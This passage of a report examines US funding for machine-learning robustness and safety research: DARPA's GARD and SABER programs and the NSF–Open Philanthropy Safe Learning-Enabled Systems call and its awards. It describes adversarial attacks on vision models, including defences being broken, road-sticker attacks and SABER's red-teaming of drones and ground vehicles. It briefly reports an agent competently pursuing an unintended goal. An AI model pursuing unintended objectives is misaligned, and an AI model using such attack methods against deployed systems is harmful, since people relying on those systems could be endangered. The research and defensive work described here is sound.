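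DARPA gave the tools away because it wanted to protect civilian systems as well as military ones. Draper worried that an adversary could paralyse a city by making its self-driving cars crash. He expected IBM and Two Six to maintain the tools after the funding ended.

### Whether the defences worked

DARPA has published very little about how well GARD's defences performed. DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, describes the tools but gives no results. In March 2024, Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). "State-of-the-art" only means that the defences were better than the alternatives, which were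 poor. No public result for the phase 3 goals has turned up, so we can't tell whether any team met them. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending on schedule.

In 2020 Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, whose funders included GARD, published a defence that works like a honeypot. While training the network, the defenders plant a weakness in it, so that a particular small pattern makes it answer "cat", for example. An attacker's algorithm that searches for a way to get that answer tends to find this shortcut. Inputs that use the shortcut cause recognisable activity inside the network, so the defenders can spot and reject them.

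Carlini, who worked at Google, broke the basic version of the defence that same year. He searched for input changes that both produced the wrong answer and kept the network's internal activity unlike the planted pattern. The detector caught none of his inputs, and the Chicago team strengthened the defence in response.

This happened throughout the field. Also in 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues took thirteen recently published defences, chosen as examples from across the field, and got past all of them. Most of the original papers described attempts to test against attackers who knew about the defence, but those tests were too weak or used the wrong methods.

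Given these results, I think DARPA's reliance on published attacks looks like the weakest part of the program's design. The evaluators could adapt a published attack to a new setting, but breaking a new defence usually takes an attack designed specifically for it. A team's defence could score well against every attack in the library and still be broken by Carlini a month later. Google's broken examples were partly meant to address this by teaching defenders to attack their own work properly.

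Draper said he didn't think it was possible to find "one defense that will be perfect forever", despite the word "Guaranteeing" in the program's name. He compared the problem to ordinary computer security, where people keep updating their defences. He also said that theory was still behind practice. In cryptography, a designer can work out roughly how much harder a longer key is to break, but nobody could do the equivalent for a neural network.

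### Whether anyone called it safety

DARPA publicly used the word "safety" to describe the problem. Its 2019 press release described adversarial attacks as an "acute safety challenge", and Siegelmann said, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." The 2021 release about the tools again called the problem a "safety challenge".

The research description in DARPA's call for proposals runs to more than a dozen pages on deception, attacks, vulnerability and defence, and does not use the word "safety". The closest phrase is "identifying unsafe situations", which it describes as part of a good defence. Bidders had no reason to present their work as AI safety, and DARPA had no way to reward them for doing so.

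The universities mostly described the work as security research. Maryland said Goldstein's award would fund study of "the security of machine learning methods". Herd (2020) wrote in the university's news service that the team would make sure adversaries "can't penetrate" machine-learning systems, and mentioned safety only as a benefit machine learning might bring to self-driving cars. The university's computing institute, UMIACS, ran the story under the headline *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Georgia Tech announced that its researchers would strengthen "cybersecurity defenses", though it admitted that there were no known real-world attacks on those systems.

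Intel's wording was less consistent. The company also called the work cybersecurity, but said that AI in autonomous machines needed better "stability, safety and security". Later, Intel's *Security in AI* described simulation tools from GARD as helping with the "safe deployment" of machines that use machine learning.

Draper used "safety critical" in the ordinary engineering sense. He said a bad film recommendation is an inconvenience, but "if someone disables the brakes on my car, that's a completely different story".

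His interviewer then asked whether GARD also looked at the dangers of powerful AI itself. Draper took this as a question about misuse, and said OpenAI had worried about how people might use a system that was working correctly. He thought regulators and policy experts should deal with that, while GARD dealt with adversaries who stop a system from doing what it should. By his account, GARD was not working on misuse, or on the accidents and loss of control that people in AI safety had in mind.

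So GARD is weak evidence that federal money pushed robustness research toward AI safety. DARPA mentioned safety in its publicity, but the researchers kept calling themselves security researchers, and the scores used to judge teams did not depend on whether the work was called safety or security.

### From defending models to attacking military ones

DARPA regarded GARD as basic research, so it excluded attacks on military systems and work on military datasets. A year after GARD wound down, DARPA announced a program for military AI, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER,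 said soldiers "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure and resilient".

DARPA's web page for *SABER* explains why research like GARD's was not enough. Researchers had worked a lot on distribution shift, and others had shown since 2014 that attackers can manipulate AI, but mostly under controlled conditions. Nobody had shown such attacks in real operations, so the risks to AI on the battlefield were "largely unknown". DARPA planned to test ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

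The red team can combine physical tricks, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare (jamming or faking signals). In his briefing for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) limited these to attacks that make the AI itself go wrong. Breaking into a drone's data feed so that its vision model misidentifies a target would count, but crashing its computer would not.

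The first exercise targets a driverless ground vehicle that has to cross rough terrain. Its developers try to raise its average speed, and the red team tries to lower it by confusing the vehicle's perception. The second targets a drone that uses AI to finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming cuts off its human operator. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

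Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness, R, is

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T is the time needed to produce the attack, and C is its cost. Bastian scales T and C to a common range, and the weights θ add up to 1. (P has nothing to do with the P in GARD's formulas.) Suppose a vehicle that averages 10 mph slows to 6 mph under attack, so P is 0.6, and suppose T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights the bottom of the fraction is 0.5 and R is 2. If a later attack slows the vehicle to 4 mph and T falls to 0.4, R rises to 2.5, an increase of 25%. Bastian's target is a 20% increase over the first experiment by the third, and 40% by the fourth.

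R can also rise without more damage. If the vehicle still manages 6 mph but the attack becomes quicker and cheaper, with T at 0.3 and C at 0.2, R rises by about 36%. That is reasonable in a measure of the red team, since cheap attacks are more dangerous. Bastian calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, which is odder because 1/R is highest when attacks are slow, expensive and ineffective.

GARD's researchers were not supposed to invent attacks, but in its 2025 announcement DARPA asked bidders only for ways of producing "novel AI attack effects". The word "safety" appears once on Bastian's slides, which list "overall vehicle safety" among the things the red team can indirectly affect.

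SABER also suits a different kind of organisation than GARD did. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that a team with only hacking skills "would definitely be competitive", because it would merge the winners into a single red team. Under Bastian's plan, national laboratories and defence research centres, some of them affiliated with universities, develop new attacks alongside companies. The plan also separates controlled and classified work from the rest, whereas GARD's teams put their tools online for anyone to download. AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the NSF, is a likelier place to apply for funding for open university research on robustness.

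## Why did the NSF and Open Philanthropy fund a safety program together?

The NSF planned to spend $20 million on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards that total. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away their fortune. It chose the grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, usually paid for them, so the NSF named both organisations as partners.

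Neither side had an obvious need for the other. The NSF was spending about $8.5 billion a year, so $5 million would last it roughly five hours. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety researchers directly.

### The campaign for an NSF safety topic

In January 2022, the NSF was asking the public to suggest 2023 topics for its Convergence Accelerator, which picks a few topics each year and pays teams to turn research into practical results quickly. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist who had worked on disinformation, emailed a list of people interested in AI safety and urged them to propose it as a topic. Murphy (2022) reprinted part of her email in *Action*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

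A large group of researchers had once coordinated their answers to the same request, and Dori-Hacohen credited them with getting disinformation chosen as one of two topics for 2021. That choice brought $9 million in federal grants, including some for her own research. She wanted people to do the same for AI safety by sending "distinct but related proposals." Even if the NSF chose something else, she thought, the staff who read the answers might take AI safety more seriously.

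Murphy asked volunteers to fill in a short form. The organisers would then send them a few small tasks before the 28 February deadline. He suggested that others copy the post for biosecurity, but doubted the NSF would see animal welfare as a scientific question.

For 2023 the Convergence Accelerator chose water, chemical sensing and designs inspired by biology instead of the campaign's topic. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems came from a different part of the NSF, the computer science directorate, which published the program's call for proposals on 27 February 2023.

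### The negotiation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, announced the call for proposals to other AI safety researchers. He said it followed a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. He didn't say who had negotiated or what they had disagreed about, and no public record of the talks has turned up.

A year of negotiation would have started around February 2022, while the campaign was collecting answers for the Convergence Accelerator. The same small community was behind both, so one may have helped the other, but the dates are the only evidence for this.

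Hendrycks's research agenda fitted the program. In 2021 he and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which sorted the field into four areas and put robustness and monitoring first. The call for proposals also opens with robustness to extreme events and monitoring for unsafe behaviour. This overlap doesn't show that he wrote any of the call, because engineers who worked on Assured Autonomy would have chosen the same two subjects.

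The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* attributes the program to concern about autonomous systems and does not mention a negotiation. Both accounts can be true, because Open Philanthropy's offer may have turned the NSF staff's interest into a program with its own budget.

### What each side said it wanted

Open Philanthropy said its grant would support projects aimed at "finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems". It filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", an area of its work mostly concerned with catastrophes that much more capable systems might cause.

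Open Philanthropy did not explain why it wanted to go through the NSF, but there are some likely reasons. The NSF contributed three dollars for every one from Open Philanthropy. It could also reach professors who had never heard of Open Philanthropy or would have hesitated to apply to it. And university hiring and promotion committees value federal grants. Supporters of the 2022 campaign had made this last argument, and some thought the respectability was worth more than the money.

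The three-to-one match is less impressive if the NSF would have funded similar research anyway. Its cyber-physical systems program could have funded much of the research on safe robots. Open Philanthropy's $5 million had the most effect if it led the NSF to fund projects that the agency would otherwise have rejected, or that nobody would have proposed.

The NSF said in the call that it was funding the program because AI systems were growing quickly, gaining new abilities and moving into high-stakes settings. When the NSF announced the first grants, worth $10.9 million, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that they sent "a clear message to the AI research community" that the agency considered safety paramount. He was presenting the program partly as a signal, which Dori-Hacohen had also hoped to get from the NSF.

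The workshop report also gives an economic reason for public funding. Safety is hard to make money from, so companies give it lower priority, which makes it a good subject for academics with government grants. A charity could justify its own grants the same way.

The call referred to the partners' "joint goals", although the NSF's examples were mostly systems already in use and Open Philanthropy was worried about advanced AI. The methods for addressing these concerns overlapped more than the concerns themselves. An engineer wants the taxiing aircraft's monitor to detect fog, while a researcher worried about advanced AI hopes that a descendant of the same method will detect when a much more powerful system starts to behave strangely. The partners could therefore support the same grant without agreeing about which danger mattered more.

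### Who decided what

The NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, with up to five smaller ones of at most $800,000 and up to four larger ones of at most $1.5 million. If all nine had been for the maximum amount, they would have used the year's whole budget of $10 million.

The NSF ran the peer review and decided who won. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could "only observe". They could see information about the proposals, the reviews without the reviewers' names, and the panels' summaries. After the awards, the NSF would pass on what it learned from the researchers' annual and final reports. The call gave Open Philanthropy's staff no vote, though at least one person in the AI safety community later assumed they had helped judge the proposals.

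Observing still had some value, because the two funders could apparently read the anonymous reviews of every proposal, while an applicant to the NSF receives only those of their own. A foundation that also made its own grants could learn which professors wanted to work on safety and what experts thought of their plans, including plans that the NSF rejected.

Employees of the NSF and Open Philanthropy could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing letters of support. Otherwise, someone who had read the first round's reviews could have helped a friend apply in the second. People who had received Open Philanthropy grants could apply like anyone else.

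Grant recipients had to acknowledge the partners in their publications. The NSF's sample wording states that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provided funds "to the National Science Foundation", without distinguishing projects that used their money from those that did not. A professor with an NSF grant for safe robots therefore also had to acknowledge a foundation whose main interest in AI was preventing catastrophe.

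All of these rules applied after the NSF had published the call. They did not limit what the funders could ask for during the negotiation, when the partners were presumably deciding what the program would cover. A funder that helps choose the topic can influence what gets funded without voting on each proposal.

### Earlier partnerships

The NSF had shared the cost of programs with outside funders before. In 2019 it started a program on fairness in AI with Amazon, and each promised up to $10 million over three years. The NSF said that Amazon would play no part in choosing the winners. In 2020 it joined the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, to fund two collaborations on the theory of deep learning with $10 million each over five years.

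The safety program was ordinary by those standards. Its total was the same $20 million, and Open Philanthropy's share was half of Amazon's. It differed in its co-funder's motive. Amazon sold AI products and had a commercial interest in how people judged their fairness, while the Simons Foundation wanted better mathematics. Open Philanthropy wanted to build up a research field that most computer scientists did not yet take seriously.

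### Whether a private funder should shape a public program

The Amazon program drew sharper criticism. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the NSF was lending a company the legitimacy of its review process. He thought this made public research a weaker counterweight to industry-funded research, and that companies should not frame the study of their own systems.

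Part of that argument applies to Open Philanthropy. It did not sell AI, so it had no product to protect, but it had ties to companies that did. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying, through another organisation, for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told *Politico* that these advisers drew attention to speculative disasters and away from the harm AI was already doing.

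That article was about policy staff, and the NSF program seems to have attracted little criticism of this kind. Under the program's rules, the NSF kept control of the reviews and the awards, which answers the charge that a billionaire's foundation picked the winners. But only an account of the negotiation could show who picked the subject.

The call contains little sign that Open Philanthropy imposed its priorities. It never mentions human extinction or the loss of control over AI. Its list of failures to avoid does include "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in AI safety, but the phrase appears only once, beside prediction errors and crashes.

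### Whether the NSF could fund the right research

Some people in AI safety feared the opposite, that the NSF would take the name and ignore their priorities. They raised this in January 2022 in the comments on Murphy's post, a year before the partnership, so they were objecting to the campaign.

A commenter using the name Larks argued that AI safety was not short of money. At least four major groups already funded it, with simple applications and quick decisions, and they struggled to find enough good applicants. NSF applications took much longer to write and more than six months to evaluate. Larks predicted that good safety researchers would therefore seek funding elsewhere, and that the NSF's money would go to academics in neighbouring fields who were "able to reframe their research as corresponding to 'safety'".

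Murphy accepted that some money would be wasted but thought the chance of good research was worth it. He pointed out that the NSF's request linked to a 2019 federal plan for AI research, which discussed systems with badly specified goals and the long-term problem of aligning AI with human values. He also warned that the surplus of private money might not last. His caution proved justified in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it a fund that had quickly become one of the largest sources of AI safety grants.

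But Larks was right about the scale. Larks doubted that the NSF would spend even 2% of its budget, or $170 million, on AI safety in 2023, and added that private donors could cover that much if the proposals were good. The NSF planned to contribute $7.5 million a year to the safety program, less than 0.1% of its budget. It moved slightly faster than Larks expected. Applications closed on 26 May 2023, and the NSF announced the winners on 31 October.

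Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought NSF involvement would probably do more harm than good. He had talked to several people in AI safety and effective altruism who had taken government grants, and believed they had regretted it every time because the money distorted their research. He also worried that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could encourage a race to build it. He called this a very rough outline and named none of the people, so his evidence is hard to weigh.

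His example of a field that public money had derailed was nanotechnology. He didn't give details, but the usual version of the story is that the US government started a large nanotechnology program in 2000, and chemists and materials scientists began calling their existing work nanotechnology. Little of the money went to research on the molecular machines that had made the idea famous.

To prevent this, Murphy suggested that supporters ask the NSF to fund only something specific, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network carries out internally. Most safety researchers agreed that this was useful, and it would be harder to pass off unrelated work under that name. The NSF's eventual call gave applicants a much wider choice. It mentions reverse-engineering a model's internal logic as something that safety may require "in some instances".

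Larks had worried that reviewers would have impressive qualifications but little understanding of AI safety. The rules that protected the program from private influence made this problem harder to solve. Open Philanthropy employed people to judge such research, and under the terms of the partnership they could read the reviews but not correct them. The NSF could have recruited outside safety researchers as reviewers, but it keeps reviewers' names confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many it recruited.

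Most of the winners did come from neighbouring fields, as Larks predicted, but they had less to reframe than Larks assumed. Engineers who prove that a vehicle will not hit anything had been calling their subject "safety" for decades.

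## What did the NSF's safety call make applicants write?

Researchers who applied to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had to make their case for safety under four headings: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. The NSF warned that it would return a proposal without review if any of these sections was missing. It also asked applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:" and gave them 15 pages to describe the project. Engineers who already worked on verifying vehicles could apply, but they would have to rewrite their proposals around the NSF's idea of safety.

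### What the NSF meant by "safe"

The NSF considered a learning-enabled system safe if "undesirable system behaviors do not arise" once people are using it. Some of these behaviours are obvious, such as a wrong prediction or a crash, but the NSF also included two failures that may go unnoticed. A model can report high confidence about inputs unlike its training data. For example, a model trained only on adults' X-rays might rate a child's X-ray 97% likely to be normal. A model can also be "competently achieving unintended objectives", meaning that it is good at pursuing the wrong goal.

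Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the second kind of failure in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where a coin always sat at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it, skilfully dodging obstacles on its way to the right-hand end. It would have received full marks if tested on the original levels. The NSF repeated its list of failures, including this one, when it invited applicants to a webinar in April 2023.

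The call also criticised the usual practice of testing models by counting right answers on a fixed set of examples. If none of those examples contains glare, the score is almost no evidence of how the model handles glare. But the NSF thought that verifying a system for every possible input might be impossible. As a middle course, it suggested systematically generating test data from operating environments that are "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)". Applicants therefore had to decide how adverse those environments should be.

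The NSF said it would count the program as a success if future developers could explain informally why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments, and then back up the explanation with rigorous evidence. DARPA's assurance cases also combined an explanation with evidence. According to Federal News Network, the NSF wanted to apply to software the safety principles that engineers had learned from bridges and airplanes.

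### The four sections

The NSF wanted the following under each heading:

- **Components:** which parts of the system there are, including the learned ones, and why they suit the system.
- **Rationale:** what safety means for the whole system, in plain language, and why it is critical. The definition could be mathematical or based on experiments, but a mathematical one had to be unambiguous and account for error.
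- **Safety Plan:** the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and a technique, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how far it has the safety properties.
- **Validation:** a plan to check the technique through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems, which could be smaller than full size.

The Rationale was harder to write than it looked, because applicants had to be specific and still keep it readable. For example, "The car stays in its lane" is plain but vague, because it leaves out how often, on which roads and in what weather.

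The NSF also wanted safety to be "end-to-end", so applicants had to connect any theorem about a neural network to the safety of the whole system. A proof that small changes to an image never alter a network's answer, for example, doesn't show whether a car using that network can brake in time.

The NSF offered Foundation projects of up to three years and larger Synergy projects of up to four. Synergy applicants had to plan experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, or the NSF would return their proposals without review. A theorist who wanted the larger grant therefore needed a robot, a medical tool or some other working system, and probably a colleague who knew how to run it.

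Reviewers judged all proposals on the NSF's two usual criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and on four more that matched the required sections almost word for word. They were supposed to check, for example, whether the planned validation was "rigorous (as opposed to ad-hoc)". None of the four was about the size of the danger a project addressed. A project on warehouse robots and one on much more capable future systems had to meet the same standard of argument.

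The NSF set no numerical targets. DARPA had told its GARD teams what share of lost accuracy to recover in each phase, but NSF applicants defined both the safety property and the method for showing that a system had it. They could therefore choose a property they already knew how to prove. The main check on this was the requirement to explain why the property was critical.

The sections suit vehicles better than chatbots. An engineer can assume that a delivery robot will travel at walking pace on dry pavements, but a chatbot's environment includes anything its users type. The call covered general-purpose models and listed "reliability under human error" as an example of safety, so an applicant could study how a chatbot responds to a badly worded medical question. But the NSF had excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, such as a user who deliberately words the question to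 get forbidden advice.

### Where the wording came from

The NSF gave no sources for its phrases, so tracing them means comparing the wording and looking at who was involved.

The connection with engineering is clearer. "Specification", "synthesis" and "verification" are common terms in formal methods, and control theorists routinely prove guarantees about a whole machine and its surroundings. The requirement to state assumptions about the environment resembles assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. They prove that one part of a system works correctly as long as the rest meets certain conditions, then separately prove that the rest meets them. Three of the four program officers on the call came from formal methods or cyber-physical systems, so they could have written these passages without outside help.

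The phrase "competently achieving unintended objectives" probably came from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2022, a few months before the call, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper on goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal. The NSF's wording is very close to theirs. Langosco's agent was one of the standard examples. Such a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one, so "bad specification," the term an engineer would more naturally have used, would have misdescribed the problem.

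The NSF also wrote that safety may require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find behaviour that testing from the outside would miss. Chris Olah and colleagues had used the term reverse-engineering for this kind of work since 2020. The NSF mentioned adapting a model's internal logic directly, which resembles a 2022 method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed a few of a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

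*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and three colleagues, has four headings of its own, and the NSF's call matches them unevenly:

- **Robustness** covers rare, extreme events and adversarial attacks. The NSF asked for resilience to extreme events and "tail-risks", and excluded security against attacks.
- **Monitoring** covers spotting anomalies, getting models to report their confidence accurately, and finding hidden behaviour inside them. All three appear in the call.
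- **Alignment** covers giving systems the right goals. The phrase about unintended objectives is the only clear trace of it.
- **Systemic safety** covers the wider setting, including the use of machine learning to improve cybersecurity. The call has nothing equivalent.

The match on monitoring is close enough to suggest that somebody involved knew the paper or the research behind it. If Hendrycks influenced the text, he didn't get all of his agenda into it, since it leaves out adversarial attacks, which made up half of his first heading.

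### Whether the call kept out work on AI capabilities

The NSF listed four kinds of proposal that it would not fund. It ruled out research on adversaries, projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing issues such as uncertainty or changing conditions, and projects on learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on safety. It also ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a "downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

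AI safety researchers argued about the last of these. Hendrycks, in *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, told them that research with "high capabilities externalities" was explicitly out of scope. A capabilities externality is a side effect that makes AI systems more powerful in general. Many people in AI safety want to avoid them because they fear that safety research could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

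A commenter disagreed, reading the NSF's rule as excluding only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on the usual measures. The commenter doubted that the rule also excluded research that improves a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and of its circumstances), or tools for understanding models that would do more to help people build stronger systems than safer ones.

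In one hypothetical project, a lab makes its lane-keeping network ten times larger, its error rate falls from 5% to 3%, and the car drifts out of its lane less often. The NSF would reject this proposal because the safety gain comes entirely from better accuracy. In another, a lab works out how the network recognises lane markings, uses this to find dangerous mistakes, and discovers along the way how to train any vision network in half the time. That discovery could advance AI capabilities far more than the larger network did, but the rule doesn't apply because the safety gain doesn't depend on it.

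The commenter's reading fits the text better. The rule covers how a project makes a system safer and doesn't limit what else the project may do. Elsewhere in the call, the NSF wanted research to apply to "state-of-the-art learning systems" and welcomed methods for "improving the performance" of systems by adapting their internal logic. Both could easily help people build more capable AI. Hendrycks may have been describing what the program's negotiators hoped for, but a reviewer who followed the published wording would have had no grounds to reject the second lab.

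### How the NSF and DARPA divided robustness

DARPA had excluded "general noise robustness" from GARD in 2019 because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. In the toy cat classifier from earlier, an attacker who moves each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01 in the most damaging direction lowers the total by 1. If each pixel instead moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. The attack is about a hundred times stronger than noise of the same size, so passing a noise test is very weak evidence of resistance to attack.

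The NSF gave no reason for excluding adversaries from its safety program, but the most likely one is that its cybersecurity program already funded that work. In its October 2021 cybersecurity call, the NSF asked for research on "adversarial ML threats in model training, deployment, and reuse" and expected to spend $69 million a year across all its topics, nearly seven times the safety program's annual budget. The cybersecurity program also accepted proposals at any time, so a researcher whom the safety program turned away for studying attackers could apply there instead.

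The table shows how the three calls treated different kinds of research.

| Research | GARD | NSF cybersecurity | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a model against altered inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coping with random noise | No | Only if it bears on security or privacy | Yes |
| Coping with fog or an unfamiliar hospital | Not its subject | Only if it bears on security or privacy | Yes |
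| Detecting strange inputs, with no other defence | No | Yes, if the inputs are attacks | Only as part of a case for the whole system |
| Stopping people from extracting private training data | No | Yes | No |

Nobody seems to have planned this division. The two agencies wrote their calls four years apart, and GARD had picked its teams long before the safety program existed, so researchers never had to choose between the two programs. DARPA said it wanted systems to be robust to "the perturbations encountered in real-world operation", although it would not fund work on noise in general.

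The NSF excluded research on security against adversaries, but it didn't exclude adversarial methods. In the first round it funded a University of Virginia project with "Adversarial scenarios" in its title, which it described as a way to stress-test the software of autonomous vehicles. An algorithm that searches for the worst traffic situation does much the same job as one that searches for the worst change to an image, except that nobody is trying to make the car crash.

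### One project, worded three ways

Suppose a university team wants to certify a neural network that keeps a car in its lane. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers accordingly. The numbers in this example are invented.

The lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so the car can drift 0.9 metres from the centre before a wheel touches the line. The team proves that the controller keeps the car within 0.3 + 1.5e metres of the centre, where e is the network's largest error in metres. On ordinary test images, the error is at most 0.15 metres. A verifier then shows that if every pixel changes by up to 0.01, the estimate moves by at most another 0.2 metres. Together these give

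$$e \le 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, \qquad 0.3 + 1.5 \times 0.35 = 0.825 < 0.9$$

so the wheels stay inside the lines, provided the error on new images is no larger than it was in the tests.

The team's GARD proposal might begin, "We will defend networks that locate objects and road markings against an attacker who alters what the camera sees." The DARPA call asked how a defence would work against physical attacks. The team's verifier covers faint changes to every pixel, but a sticker on the road changes a few pixels completely, so the team would need a new theorem, for example one that covers any patch up to 2% of the image.

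This version would say little about the car, because GARD's main scores measured accuracy under attack, not whether a vehicle stayed in its lane. Lane-keeping would also be only one example, since DARPA required teams to address several applications, such as detecting and classifying objects. The team would run published attacks against its defence and compare the results with those from adversarial training. It could not invent the sticker attack itself, but researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported one in 2019, using small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla towards the wrong lane.

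**For the NSF's cybersecurity program**, the team would describe the attacker in much more detail: "The attacker knows how the network works and can put tape on a public road, but cannot touch the car or its software." The NSF said all core research proposals should include a clear threat model and discuss the risks of the research. Here, one risk is that publishing a reliable way to push cars out of their lanes could get somebody killed. The team would also need the section on relevance and keywords that the program had already required in 2018.

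This version uses the car again, because the NSF wanted research that used "fundamental physical properties" to protect machines. Suppose the car never moves sideways faster than 1 metre per second and the camera takes ten images a second. The true distance from the centre can then change by only 0.1 metres between images. If the network's estimate jumps by 0.6 metres, something is wrong, and the car can ignore that image. An attacker could get around this check by shifting the estimate a little at a time, so the experiments would have to include gradual attacks as well as sudden ones. The NSF discouraged work on a single device or vulnerability, so the team would also need to show that the idea works on other machines, such as drones.

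In the program's next call, the NSF added the security of generative AI as a topic. The call after that renamed the program Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, and the NSF's engineering directorate did not take part, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' briefing *Funding Opportunity NSF Releases SaTC 2.0 Solicitation* (2024). The lane-keeping team could still have described its work as security research under either call.

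A proposal to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has to leave out the attacker. It might begin, "We will show that the car stays in its lane on marked highways, in daylight and in rain." The verifier's result still holds, because the mathematics doesn't depend on who or what changed the pixels, and the team could present it as protection against a noisy camera. But it would be a small part of the argument, since rain and low sun change many pixels by far more than 0.01.

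Most of the new work would be in the Safety Plan. The team would state its assumptions, such as a speed below 30 metres per second and lane markings that are at least half intact. It would then vary the rain, the angle of the sun and the wear on the paint in a simulator. If the car stayed in its lane on 3,000 randomly chosen simulated drives, the team could say with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than about one drive in 1,000. That claim depends on how well the simulator's mix of conditions matches real driving, which is why the NSF wanted applicants to spell out their assumptions. The team would also add a monitor to detect conditions outside those assumptions, such as snow, and a plan for what the car does when they occur.

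Under Components, the team would explain why hand-written rules could not find the lane markings reliably enough. Under Rationale, it would define what counts as staying in the lane and explain why leaving it at highway speed is dangerous. Under Validation, it would compare the simulator with a real vehicle, perhaps a small-scale one.

The team would have to drop the sticker experiments from a safety proposal, but it might be able to keep the ones with tape on the road. Road crews leave old lane tape behind, and it can mislead a network by accident. For the safety program, the team could place tape in the simulator about as often as it appears on real roads and count the failures. For the cybersecurity program, it would search for the tape placement that does the most damage.

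## Who won the NSF safety grants, and what did they study?

Most of the winning projects resembled the lane-keeping one. They studied machines that move and have learned components, and planned to show that each machine as a whole stays safe. The NSF announced the grants on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Eleven projects at 15 universities shared $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each. Penn, Berkeley and the University of Illinois each took part in two projects.

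The NSF announcement gives no amounts for individual projects, but the total allows a guess at the mix of grants. Foundation grants were capped at $800,000 and Synergy grants at $1.5 million, so the eleven awards could reach $10.9 million only if at least three were Synergy grants. Three Synergy and eight Foundation grants at the maximum come to exactly $10.9 million. That may be a coincidence, but applicants tend to ask for as much as they can get.

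### Sorting the awards

Anyone can repeat the count below from the titles and short summaries in the NSF's announcement. Take the rules in order and stop at the first one that fits:

1. If the project is about generative AI, put it under language and generative models.
2. If the title or summary mentions specifications, formal methods or verification, put it under formal verification.
3. If it mentions robots, vehicles, power systems or autonomous systems, put it under control and robotics.
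4. Put anything left under learning theory and uncertainty.

| Group | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Control and robotics | 5 | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Penn and Berkeley; Virginia |
| Formal verification | 2 | Nebraska and Augusta; Penn |
| Learning theory and uncertainty | 2 | Wisconsin; Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State |
| Language and generative models | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |

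The Penn and Berkeley project is an exception, because the rules alone would put it under learning theory but its investigators planned to test their methods on a walking robot. The Michigan project and Penn's verification project are borderline, because both concern reinforcement learning, which engineers often use to control machines. Someone else could therefore count seven projects in control and robotics. Only two of the eleven projects were about the kind of model that most worried people in AI safety in 2023.

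The winners of the second round, which had a deadline of 16 January 2024, are harder to identify. The Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization (CPS-VO), the online community mentioned earlier, has abstracts for two projects from that round, one at Georgia Tech and Cornell and one at Purdue. Both run from October 2024 to September 2027. There were almost certainly more, because the NSF planned to spend $10 million a year and two grants could use at most $3 million of it.

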